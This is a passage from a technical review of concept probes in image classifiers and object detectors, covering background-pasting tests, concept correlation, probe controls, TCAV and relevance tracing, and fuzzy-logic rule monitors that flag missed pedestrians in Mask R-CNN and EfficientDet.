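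To avoid backgrounds that already contained the object, they discarded any image for which a separate classifier listed the object among its five best guesses. They then took probes trained on ordinary photographs and tested them on objects pasted onto ten types of scene. The table shows selected results for Net2Vec probes on late layers. Each figure is the relative change in IoU, in per cent, compared with the same concept on arbitrary pasted backgrounds, averaged over all seven networks:

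| Concept | Road | Field | Indoors | Machinery | Original background |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | −2.3 | +1.1 | −1.7 | −6.9 | −6.3 |
| Car | −6.8 | +10.9 | −17.8 | −27.5 | −6.2 |
| Train | −4.9 | +14.8 | −22.8 | −32.5 | +12.2 |
| Horse | −0.1 | +8.0 | −12.5 | −15.1 | +7.9 |
| Cat | +2.1 | −1.9 | +8.4 | −0.3 | +10.6 |
| Red fox | −0.9 | +3.5 | −10.0 | −15.4 | +8.1 |

Net2Vec probes on late layers had an average IoU of 0.45. A relative fall of 32.5 per cent would reduce that to 0.30, and one of 6.8 per cent would reduce it to 0.42. Schwalbe and colleagues report similar trends across the networks, but these averages don't show how large the effect was in YOLOv5s or DETR alone.

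Some backgrounds are harder than others. The machinery scenes were all engine rooms, which are full of edges and textures, and they lowered the score for nearly every concept. Field backgrounds raised the score for 18 of the 20 Pascal VOC concepts, by an average of 7.1 per cent across all 20. The horse's gain of 8.0 per cent is therefore little evidence that its probe relies on grass, especially since trains gained more.

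Indoor scenes give clearer evidence of a learned association. They lowered the score for most concepts but raised it for cats (8.4 per cent), television monitors (5.4), sofas (2.2) and potted plants (2.0), which are all common indoors. The general difficulty of indoor scenes cannot explain why they raised these scores but lowered those for horses and trains.

The study's main warning, that probes do worse on wild animals when the animals are on roads, has much less support. For Net2Vec, the score fell by 0.9 per cent for red foxes and 2.2 per cent for African elephants, and rose by 0.7 per cent for wild boar. With only ten test photographs of each animal, changes this small could easily be due to chance.

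The probe's worse result for cars on roads is ambiguous for a different reason. It could mean that the probe doesn't use roads as evidence for cars, or it could come from how errors are counted. Photographs of highways often contain other cars, and the mask covers only the pasted one, so marking the others correctly would count as an error. The filter probably missed some of these images. Schwalbe and colleagues found the same trends without the filter and argue that such errors cannot fully explain similar drops for trains and streetcars.

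### Training on random backgrounds

Schwalbe and colleagues then trained new probes on objects with random backgrounds. The resulting concept vectors differed substantially from the ordinary ones. Vectors trained with pasted scenes also differed from those trained with patchworks, but less so. Local concept embeddings, each fitted to a single photograph, changed even more, but averaging them removed most of the difference.

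The comparison covers vectors from different kinds of training data, but not vectors from repeated training on the same data. In the earlier stability tests, vectors from probes with one weight per channel had a similarity as low as 0.86 between runs on some layers. Part of the change in the vectors could therefore come from retraining alone.

The change in IoU is easier to interpret. The new probes did better on pasted backgrounds at every depth, most clearly in early layers, and lost little or nothing on the original photographs. Using up to 32 random backgrounds per photograph brought no gain over using one. The patchworks had no clear advantage over single pasted scenes.

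Scores improved most consistently for cows, dogs, dining tables, motorbikes and people. The scores for people improved even though they had varied relatively little between types of background. A probe can do equally badly on several backgrounds, and comparing its scores across them would not show this. Retraining gives a better estimate of the score achievable from the layer.

### Bias in the data and bias in the network

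Schwalbe and colleagues also use the retrained probes to find the source of a bias. If foxes appear on random backgrounds during training, grass no longer helps the probe find them. A bias that disappears after this training probably came from the probe's original photographs. If the score still drops on roads, the bias may come from the network. For example, the network's fur channel might have a value of 0.7 for a fox on grass but 0.3 for the same fox on a road. Retraining the probe on different photographs would not change those values.

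The half of this argument that concerns the probe's data is fairly strong. The new probes did about as well as the old ones on ordinary photographs, which have no edges from cut-out objects. This is evidence against the objection that the new probes might have learned to detect those edges, which would help only on pasted images.

The conclusion about the network is weaker, because a remaining drop could have several other causes. A pasted fox has a sharp outline, the wrong lighting and often an implausible size, and such images were rare in the networks' training data. Comparing pasted scenes only with other pasted scenes removes any effect that is the same for all of them. But a cut-out edge may be obvious against a plain field and almost invisible in an engine room, so the effect of pasting could still vary with the background.

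Seven of the 20 Pascal VOC concepts, including bottles, chairs and people, had a higher IoU on pasted backgrounds than on their original ones, so pasting does not lower scores in general. But a lower score in an engine room may only mean that the object is hard to separate from pipes and valves. A person might also find that image difficult, and we wouldn't usually call that a bias.

A researcher could also separate the effect of pasting from that of the scene by pasting each fox onto grass from a different photograph, as well as onto a road. If the score fell equally in both cases, pasting would be the likely cause. If it fell only on the road, and also fell in photographs of real foxes on roads, the case for a bias in the network would be much stronger. The researcher would still have to measure separately whether the detector's own boxes depend on the background.

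### The person as background for the arm

The background study didn't test object parts, and its method doesn't transfer to them directly. Replacing everything outside a person's outline removes the street but leaves the torso, head and legs. These are an arm's most informative surroundings, because a probe that can locate the shoulders and hips can predict roughly where the arms should be.

Gonzalez-Garcia, Modolo and Ferrari, in *Objects as context for detecting their semantic parts*, measured how useful such information is. They trained a detector to find 105 parts in PASCAL-Part from each part's own region, then added information about the whole object. With AlexNet as the underlying network, the mean AP was:

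| Information used | Mean AP |
|---|---|
| Part's own region | 22.1 |
| With the object's category | 23.0 |
| With the part's expected location | 24.7 |
| With the object's appearance | 25.1 |
| With all three | 27.4 |

A separate branch of the network used the object's appearance to predict the expected location of each part. For a car seen from the side, for instance, it predicted boxes for the wheels near the lower corners. The method also raised the mean AP for partly hidden objects from 13.7 to 17.2. With VGG16 and an extra step that refines the boxes, using all three kinds of information added 4.3 points.

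The gain of about 5 points probably understates the value of context. The baseline already had some information about the object, because the features for a part's own region come from convolutional layers whose receptive fields extend past the region's edge. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues trained their networks to detect parts, so their result shows that context is useful but doesn't establish that a probe on a frozen detector uses it.

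Schwalbe's arm probe for Mask R-CNN must do more than find people, which would be the simplest shortcut. It had an IoU of 0.25 at the standard cut-off and 0.33 with a tuned one. For the 180-pixel pedestrian, the two arm lines cover about 560 pixels, and the whole person covers 5,400 if they fill half of the 60-by-180 box. A probe that marked whole people would therefore have an IoU of about 0.10.

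But a more refined shortcut could also reach that score. If the arms hang straight down, a probe could mark a strip three times as wide as the arm line along each side of the torso. That would give an IoU of 0.33 without any information about the arms. This strategy is less effective on COCO photographs, where arms are often raised or bent, but we cannot tell from the score alone how much the probe depends on it.

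The stick-figure masks may even encourage such guessing, because they can include limbs hidden behind cars. The probe can match such a label only by inferring the hidden limb from the visible parts of the person.

This also matters for the emergency-brake monitor. If its head probe relies on a general "person" signal, the probe is likely to fail when that signal is weak, which may also be when the detector misses the pedestrian. The monitor would then be least useful in the cases it was designed for.

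### Learning one concept in place of another

In *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models*, Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher (2023) studied what happens when two concepts nearly always appear together. They generated images of 3D shapes and trained networks to list the shapes in each image. In one training set, a torus (a ring) and an icosphere (a ball made of flat triangles) always appeared together. On new images where the two appeared independently, the network was right about the torus 99.5 per cent of the time but right about the icosphere only 43.1 per cent of the time. It had apparently learned to recognise the torus and used it to predict both.

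With a full training set, accuracy for the icosphere dropped only when the correlation between the two shapes was about 0.9 or higher. With less data, it dropped at lower correlations. An ordinary test set would not reveal the problem, because the shapes would appear together there too. At a correlation of 0.94, giving more weight to images with only one of the two shapes raised accuracy for the icosphere from 71.9 to 80.6 per cent.

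Heidemann and colleagues trained their networks on labels for whole images, which makes substitution easier than for a Net2Vec probe. The mask for "arm" labels the torso as background, so marking the torso lowers the probe's score. The probe can still use a nearby torso as evidence at the arm's position, just as the example probe used grass near the fox. Photographs that show an arm without a torso, or a torso without an arm, discourage this most, and a researcher could give them extra weight in training.

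Another approach is to correct the vectors after training. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) describes a method, tested on portraits and synthetic birds, that makes the vectors of correlated concepts closer to perpendicular. For body parts, this could remove real information. An arm and a torso may both involve skin, clothing and human shape, so it could be correct for their vectors to point in partly similar directions.

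### A control that isolates the arm

To find out what the probe relies on, a researcher would have to change the arm and its surroundings separately. This requires four versions of each photograph, with the arm either visible or removed and the rest of the person either visible or replaced by background. The researcher would run each version through the detector and record the probe's total at the arm's original position. The results might look like this (the values are invented):

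| | Rest of person visible | Rest of person replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Arm visible | 2.0 | −0.4 |
| Arm removed | 1.2 | −1.2 |

In this example, the arm adds 0.8 to the total, while the rest of the person adds 2.4. With a threshold of zero, the probe would mark an arm where none exists and miss an arm shown alone, even though it works well on ordinary photographs. A probe that mainly detected arms would show the opposite pattern.

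The edits themselves could also change the total, so the test needs controls for them. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) provide a good model in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*. They took networks trained to predict bird attributes, such as wing colour, and blurred the body part that each attribute describes, then compared the effect with that of blurring random regions and unrelated parts. In one type of network, blurring the correct part lowered the attribute's score by 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, only 0.003 more than blurring an unrelated part, so the score depended very little on the part it was supposed to describe.

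They also tested a network that computed each score from a single patch of 33 by 33 pixels. Its scores responded strongly to blurring, but often to blurring of the wrong part. When every bird of a species had the same labels, the network tended to use the head to predict attributes of the body, wings and tail. The strongest response was near the correct part for 80 per cent of head attributes but only 18 per cent of body attributes. With separate labels for each photograph, the figures were 59 and 46 per cent. A small receptive field therefore does not guarantee that a probe uses the right part, and accurate labels for each image also matter.

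For arms, the equivalent controls would be to edit a leg and an arm-sized patch of background. Removing the arm should lower the total at its position much more than either control edit does. Whatever replaces the arm also has to look natural, because a blurred arm is still arm-shaped. Photographs of people with one arm out of view and close-ups that show only an arm would provide a check without any editing.

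If the probe failed this test, the layer might still represent arms. The researcher could add the edited photographs to the training data, label the places where an arm had been removed as background, and retrain the probe. If the new probe no longer detected arms in those places but still found real arms in unedited photographs, the layer must contain information about the arms themselves. The original probe would then have relied on the torso because of its training data.

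## Whether the detector uses the parts it represents

Even if a probe responds to the arm itself and not to the torso, the detector may not use the information about arms that the probe finds. Suppose a layer has one channel for arms and one for heads, and the later layers compute the "person" score from the head channel alone. A probe could locate arms perfectly, yet the detector would output the same boxes if the arm channel were always zero. Unused information may be common, since only about 9 of AlexNet's 256 fifth-layer filters had a clear effect on the score for a given class.

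### Three controls

Some of a probe's score may have nothing to do with what the detector learned. Three controls help to measure this:

- **Untrained network:** The researcher trains the same probe on a copy of the detector with random weights. Random filters also respond to edges and colours, so only the difference between the two scores is due to training. For Mask R-CNN, a further copy whose backbone was trained only on ImageNet would show how much detection training adds.
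- **Shuffled labels:** Each photograph gets the arm mask of a different photograph. The masks keep their sizes and usual positions but no longer match the image. A stricter version moves each mask to another place inside the same person's outline, which tests whether the probe finds arms or only people.
- **Random concepts:** A random direction replaces the concept vector. If changing the layer's output along the "arm" direction affects the detector no more than changing it along a random one, the effect has nothing to do with arms.

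*Enabling Verification of Deep Neural Networks in Perception Tasks Using Fuzzy Logic* (Schwalbe, Wirth and Schmid, 2022) reports probes of Mask R-CNN and EfficientDet D1 but none of these controls. The 2021 comparison with AlexNet and VGG16 is a partial substitute, since it used the same kind of probes and labels for all three networks. But none of the three had random weights, so the comparison doesn't show how well a probe would do on random filters.

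### Random concepts can predict well

The third control is especially important when researchers judge concepts by how well they predict something else. In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) studied classifiers that turn a frozen network's output into scores for concepts such as "striped" or "red", then predict the category from those scores. They replaced the concept vectors with random ones and measured accuracy on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories. As the number of random vectors increased, accuracy rose and approached that of a classifier without the concept step. Named concepts did only marginally better than the same number of random vectors.

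This happens because random scores can preserve the original information. Suppose a layer has two channels, a₁ and a₂, and two random "concepts" have the scores c₁ = a₁ + 2a₂ and c₂ = 3a₁ − a₂. The classifier can recover the channels exactly, as a₁ = (c₁ + 2c₂)/7 and a₂ = (3c₁ − c₂)/7. Labelling the two scores "wheel" and "fur" would not change its accuracy.

Schmalwasser and colleagues also replaced the trained classifier with a fixed rule that gives the right category whenever the concept scores are right. On synthetic images of coloured shapes, concept vectors learned from visually different images gave 100 per cent accuracy with the trained classifier but 21 per cent with the fixed rule. The trained classifier had learned to compensate for the wrong concepts.

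The result doesn't undermine the IoU scores of part probes, because those scores compare a probe's output directly with masks of the part, and a random direction would do badly on that test. The result would matter if someone trained a safety monitor on the outputs of probes for eyes, arms and legs and took the monitor's accuracy as evidence that those outputs were meaningful.

### The direction that separates and the direction that changes

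To test whether the detector uses its representation of an arm, a researcher has to change the layer's output in the way an arm's presence would. The probe's weights may not give the right direction for this change. In one experiment by Schmalwasser and colleagues, a random quarter of the training labels were wrong. The resulting vectors identified concepts in new images with 98 per cent accuracy, but their average cosine similarity to the reference directions was 0.02.

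A two-channel example shows how a good probe can point the wrong way. Suppose channel 1 responds to arms and to bright light, while channel 2 responds only to bright light:

| Position | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Channel 1 − channel 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark, no arm | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bright, no arm | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Dark, arm | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Bright, arm | 3 | 2 | 1 |

For detecting arms, brightness is noise that is correlated across the two channels, because it adds the same amount to both. Channel 1 alone can't separate positions with arms from those without, since a bright position without an arm has a higher value than a dark position with one. A probe with weights (1, −1) separates them perfectly by subtracting the brightness. But an arm affects only channel 1, so it changes the activations by (1, 0), which is 45 degrees from the probe's direction.

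Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025), in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, call the first the decoding direction and the second the encoding direction. The decoding direction is for finding where a concept is, and the encoding direction is for testing how the prediction responds when the concept varies. They cite a formula that estimates the encoding direction s from an existing probe with weights w:

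s = cov(a, z) / var(z), where z = w·a

Here a is a pixel of the activation map. In the example, z has variance 0.25, and its covariances with channels 1 and 2 are 0.25 and 0, so s = (1, 0), which is correct. Computing s requires no labels beyond those used to train the probe.

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Neural Space*, estimate this direction directly from labelled examples. For yes-or-no labels, their "pattern" vector points from the average activation without the concept to the average with it. They tested it on images where they could add or remove the concept, such as a timestamp on a photograph of a skin lesion, and used the resulting change in activations as the true direction. Pattern vectors were closer to the true direction than ordinary probe vectors were in all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16, on all three datasets. The ordinary vectors were better at distinguishing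 images with the concept from those without it.

Pahde and colleagues trained VGG16 to associate timestamps with melanoma, and its accuracy was only 28 per cent when every test image carried a timestamp. Retraining the network to ignore the timestamp direction raised accuracy to 69 per cent with a pattern vector, but to at most 37 per cent with an ordinary one. The pattern vector's advantage was much smaller on other networks, including a vision transformer, and none of the networks were detectors. For locating parts, where separation is the aim, their results favour the ordinary probe.

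Pattern vectors exclude noise unrelated to the concept, such as brightness in the example, but not features that usually occur with it. Arms nearly always appear on people, so a pattern vector for "arm" would include a large "person" component, and changing the activations along it would test the detector's use of both. Comparing arm positions only with other positions on people would remove much of this component.

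### Measuring sensitivity with TCAV

TCAV tests use by calculating how the network's output would respond to a very small step along the concept vector v. The response is the directional derivative

S = ∇g(a)·v

where g stands for the layers after the chosen one and ∇g(a) lists how fast the output changes with each value in the activation map. If the gradient is (0.4, −0.1) and v is (0.6, 0.8), then S = 0.24 − 0.08 = 0.16, so the concept slightly raises the output. The TCAV score is the share of test images for which S is positive. A score near 0.5 means that the concept has no consistent effect.

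The choice of vector can reverse the answer. In the example with arms and brightness, suppose the later layers add the two channels, so that an arm raises the output by 1. The derivative along the probe's weights is 1 − 1 = 0, which wrongly suggests that arms have no effect. If the output is channel 2 alone, arms have no effect, but the derivative along the probe's weights is −1. The derivative along the encoding direction (1, 0) is correct in both cases, at 1 in the first and 0 in the second.

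Pahde and colleagues found this problem in trained networks too. They used drawings of birds in which a single part, such as the beak or wings, determined the category, so any accurate network had to use that part. With pattern vectors, the TCAV scores for VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0 were as far from 0.5 as possible. Ordinary vectors gave scores closer to 0.5, partly because noise elsewhere in the image outweighed the response at the part. On ResNet18, both kinds of vector gave perfect scores.

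A classifier has one score per category, but a detector has many outputs that one could differentiate. For a pedestrian in Mask R-CNN, the main choices are:

- **The category score of one box:** This tests whether the arm helps the detector recognise that person. The raw score is better than the probability, which hardly responds once the detector is confident. At a probability of 0.999, its derivative with respect to the raw score is only 0.001.
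- **The position of a box edge:** An outstretched arm might widen the box without affecting the category.
- **The mask:** The detector may use information about arms to draw the outline even if it can recognise the person without it.
- **The region proposal score:** This covers an earlier step, in which the detector decides whether a location contains any object.

Adding up the "person" scores of all boxes would combine scores for different people. If the detector missed a pedestrian, that person has no final box, so the researcher would have to use the proposal that best overlaps the labelled person.

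The layer must also feed into the chosen output. For the 180-pixel pedestrian, the category head takes its features from P2, not P5, so with the proposals held fixed, the derivative of that pedestrian's category score with respect to P5 is zero. A TCAV test at P5 would find that the score doesn't depend on arms, heads or anything else. The last ResNet stage doesn't have this problem because it feeds into every level of the pyramid.

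Even with the right vector, output and layer, TCAV measures only the response to a tiny change. The score also doesn't depend on the size of the response, so a concept scores 1 if it raises the output in every image, even very slightly. Doumanoglou and colleagues use a related test that makes larger changes and compares their effect with that of changes in random directions.

### Tracing one detection back through the channels

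Seyedmomeni and Keyvanrad (2025), in the review *Explaining What Machines See*, describe research on explaining object detectors as limited compared with that on classifiers. A common type of explanation is a heatmap of the pixels that influenced a detection. In 2023, Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues, in *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations*, pointed out that such a heatmap often looks much like the detected object's outline, and so reveals little about what the network recognised there. Their method, L-CRP, divides the explanation among the channels of a layer:

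1. Run the detector on a photograph and store the activations.
2. Choose one detected box and take its category score as the starting amount of "relevance". All other outputs start at zero.
3. Pass the relevance back through the network, one layer at a time. Each unit divides its relevance among its inputs in proportion to their contributions. If two inputs contributed 3 and 1 to a unit with a relevance of 2, they receive 1.5 and 0.5.
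4. At the chosen layer, add up each channel's relevance over all positions.
5. To see what a channel responded to, keep only that channel's relevance and pass it back to the image, which gives a heatmap for that channel alone.
6. To interpret the channel, look at the photographs in which it had the highest relevance.

The method treats each channel as a concept, although Dreyer and colleagues say it could also use directions across channels. They applied it to the detectors YOLOv5 and YOLOv6 and to two segmentation networks.

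To check that the relevant channels really affect the output, they set channels to zero, starting with the most relevant, and measured how far the box's category score fell. They also did the reverse, starting with all channels at zero and restoring the most relevant first. A better ranking produces a faster change and so a higher score:

| Channels ranked by | YOLOv5, removing | YOLOv5, restoring | YOLOv6, removing | YOLOv6, restoring |
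|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 1.49 | 2.17 | 0.82 | 1.14 |
| Gradient | 1.81 | 2.36 | 1.10 | 1.23 |
| Relevance (γ rule) | 2.07 | 2.63 | 1.34 | 1.72 |
| Relevance (ε rule) | 2.43 | 2.79 | 1.42 | 1.42 |

The two relevance rows use slightly different rules for dividing relevance. Ranking by activation did worst on every test, so a channel's strong response to something in the photograph is a poor guide to whether the detector uses that channel for a particular box. This is direct evidence that a detector can represent something without using it. The test may favour relevance somewhat, because both the test and the relevance method treat a value of zero as the absence of a concept.

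### Dogs, frisbees and surfboards

Dreyer and colleagues used the channel heatmaps to look for detections that depend on the background. For each channel, they calculated the share of positive relevance that fell outside the object's box. To check this measure, they altered the backgrounds with noise and plain colours and recorded how much each channel's relevance changed. The two measures correlated at 0.69 across the four networks.

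In YOLOv6, channels that responded to dogs were relevant for detecting frisbees. When Dreyer and colleagues edited the dog out of one photograph, the detector no longer found the frisbee. Setting the dog channels to zero lowered the frisbee score by about 6 per cent in photographs that contained both, but had no significant effect in photographs without a dog, which rules out general damage to frisbee detection as the explanation. Editing out the dog had a larger effect than zeroing the channels, which suggests that the chosen channels carry only part of the dog's influence, or that the editing also affected the frisbee.

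Removing "person" channels lowered the detector's score for surfboards, and in some photographs removing three of them made it miss the surfboard. Removing "surfboard" channels affected the detection of people less. Dreyer and colleagues link this to the training data, in which 97 per cent of photographs with a surfboard also show a person, but only 5 per cent of photographs with a person show a surfboard.

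These experiments concern whole objects in the background. Measuring the share of relevance outside the person's box would not help with body parts such as an arm, because they are inside the box. One could instead measure the share that falls on the arm's mask, but a channel that responds to skin would also score highly. Using a concept vector for "arm" instead of single channels would test more directly whether the detector uses the part.

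### Removing a direction

With a decoding direction w and an encoding direction s, a researcher can remove a concept from an activation-map pixel while leaving other information alone. If the two are scaled so that w·s = 1, and w·a is zero when the concept is absent, the edited pixel is

a′ = a − (w·a)s

In the earlier example, a bright position with an arm has values (3, 2). The probe's total is 3 − 2 = 1, so the formula subtracts (1, 0) and gives (2, 2), the values of a bright position without an arm. Using only one of the directions does not give this result. Removing everything along w gives (2.5, 2.5), which changes the brightness channel, and removing everything along s gives (0, 2), which never occurs in the table.

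The researcher then runs the rest of the detector on the edited activation map and records whether the box disappears, its score falls or its outline changes. If the detector uses its representation of the arm, edits along random directions or at positions away from the arm should have less effect. The edit must also cover enough neighbouring positions, because they may contain information about the same arm.

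The detector may use arms even if a detection survives their removal, since the head and legs may be enough. In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) address this by looking for the smallest sets of concepts whose removal changes the prediction, and the smallest sets that preserve it when every other concept on a list is removed. For one group of ship photographs, keeping only the concept "harbour" was enough for the network to predict "ship".

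Testing every set of concepts is impractical when the list is long, so Canizales and colleagues' algorithms assume that restoring a concept never turns a correct prediction into a wrong one. Schwalbe's five body parts form only 32 possible sets, so a researcher could test them all on each photograph. The tests might show, for example, that removing arms, legs or eyes separately has no effect but removing all three makes Mask R-CNN miss the person. Canizales and colleagues tested image classifiers and obtained their concept vectors from text descriptions instead of part masks, so their results don't indicate which outcome is more likely for a detector.

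### Checking rules with probe outputs

The monitor in the emergency-brake example would check rules such as "eyes usually belong to an obstacle", as Schwalbe's thesis puts it. Schwalbe and colleagues tested two such rules on Mask R-CNN and EfficientDet D1, using probes for eyes, arms, wrists, legs and ankles:

- **A body part belongs to a person.** A violation suggests that the detector has missed someone.
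- **A person has a body part.** A violation suggests that the detector has reported a person who isn't there.

For the first rule, every pixel gets a body-part value b from the probes and a person value p, which is the score of any "person" box that covers it. In one "fuzzy" version, the strength of the violation is b(1 − p), so if b is 0.8 and p is 0.1, the violation is 0.72. This keeps the uncertainty in both values, whereas ordinary logic requires rounding each to true or false first. The fuzzy versions were slightly better at finding errors.

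Schwalbe and colleagues averaged the violations over windows of 33 by 33 pixels and used the highest average as each photograph's alarm value. They counted a photograph as faulty if, judging by COCO's boxes for people, the detector had missed at least half the pixels in any such window.

They conclude that the first rule uncovers a substantial proportion of errors, including most of EfficientDet's. But at one setting, the monitor did barely better on EfficientDet than raising an alarm for every photograph would. It caught at least 98 per cent of the photographs in which EfficientDet had missed someone, and at least 60 per cent of its alarms were correct. Their reported scores imply that EfficientDet missed someone in nearly 60 per cent of the photographs, so an alarm for every photograph would catch all of these errors and be correct almost 60 per cent of the time.

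A stricter setting gives better evidence that the rule works. It caught only about 10 per cent of EfficientDet's faulty photographs, but at least 95 per cent of the alarms were correct. The reported share of 27.7 per cent faulty photographs appears to be for Mask R-CNN, where the strictest alarms were right about half the time. The rule's best F1 score for that network was 0.47, compared with 0.43 for raising an alarm on every photograph. The rule therefore detects some of Mask R-CNN's errors, but it is a weak monitor for whole photographs.

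The second rule targets much rarer errors. By Schwalbe and colleagues' definition, only 1.6 per cent of Mask R-CNN's "person" boxes were false. The rule's best F1 score was 0.25, which is low but about eight times the score for flagging every box. The rule could help engineers choose boxes to inspect by hand, but many of the boxes it flags would be correct.

The reported average scores for how well each detector satisfies the first rule are at least 0.99 for Mask R-CNN and 0.975 to 0.988 for EfficientDet. High scores are almost guaranteed, because any pixel where the probes detect no body part satisfies the rule automatically, and most pixels are background.

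### When the probe is wrong

A violation can also come from an error in the probe. Suppose that, in 1,000 photographs, the detector misses a person with a visible arm in 50, and the probe finds the arm in 40 of these. If the probe also marks a nonexistent arm in 5 per cent of the other 950, it adds about 48 false violations. More than half of all the violations then come from probe errors, even though the probe is correct in most photographs.

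The probes' IoU scores were low, especially for wrists and ankles, so mistakes are likely. Coarse grids can also cause errors. When the program enlarges a probe's mask to the size of the photograph, the marked area can extend past the edge of the person's box and break the rule there, even though the detector found the person. Schwalbe and colleagues acknowledge this problem and note that biased training examples or a poor representation in the layer can also produce wrong masks.

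The rule can also be wrong. A statue has eyes and arms, but a detector that doesn't report it as a person is behaving correctly. When Schwalbe and colleagues inspected the photographs with the strongest violations, they found that Mask R-CNN seemed to confuse features of people with those of animals and puppets. A probe that marks an arm on a puppet would produce this kind of violation even if the detector's boxes were correct.

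Other violations were real detection errors. Mask R-CNN sometimes drew too small a box around a person whose body was divided by an object in front, and EfficientDet missed people whose faces were only slightly hidden. COCO's keypoints could be used to sort many of the violations automatically. The detector is wrong if the probe and the keypoints both place an arm where there is no box, and the probe is wrong if it marks an arm where the keypoints show a fully labelled person with no arm there.
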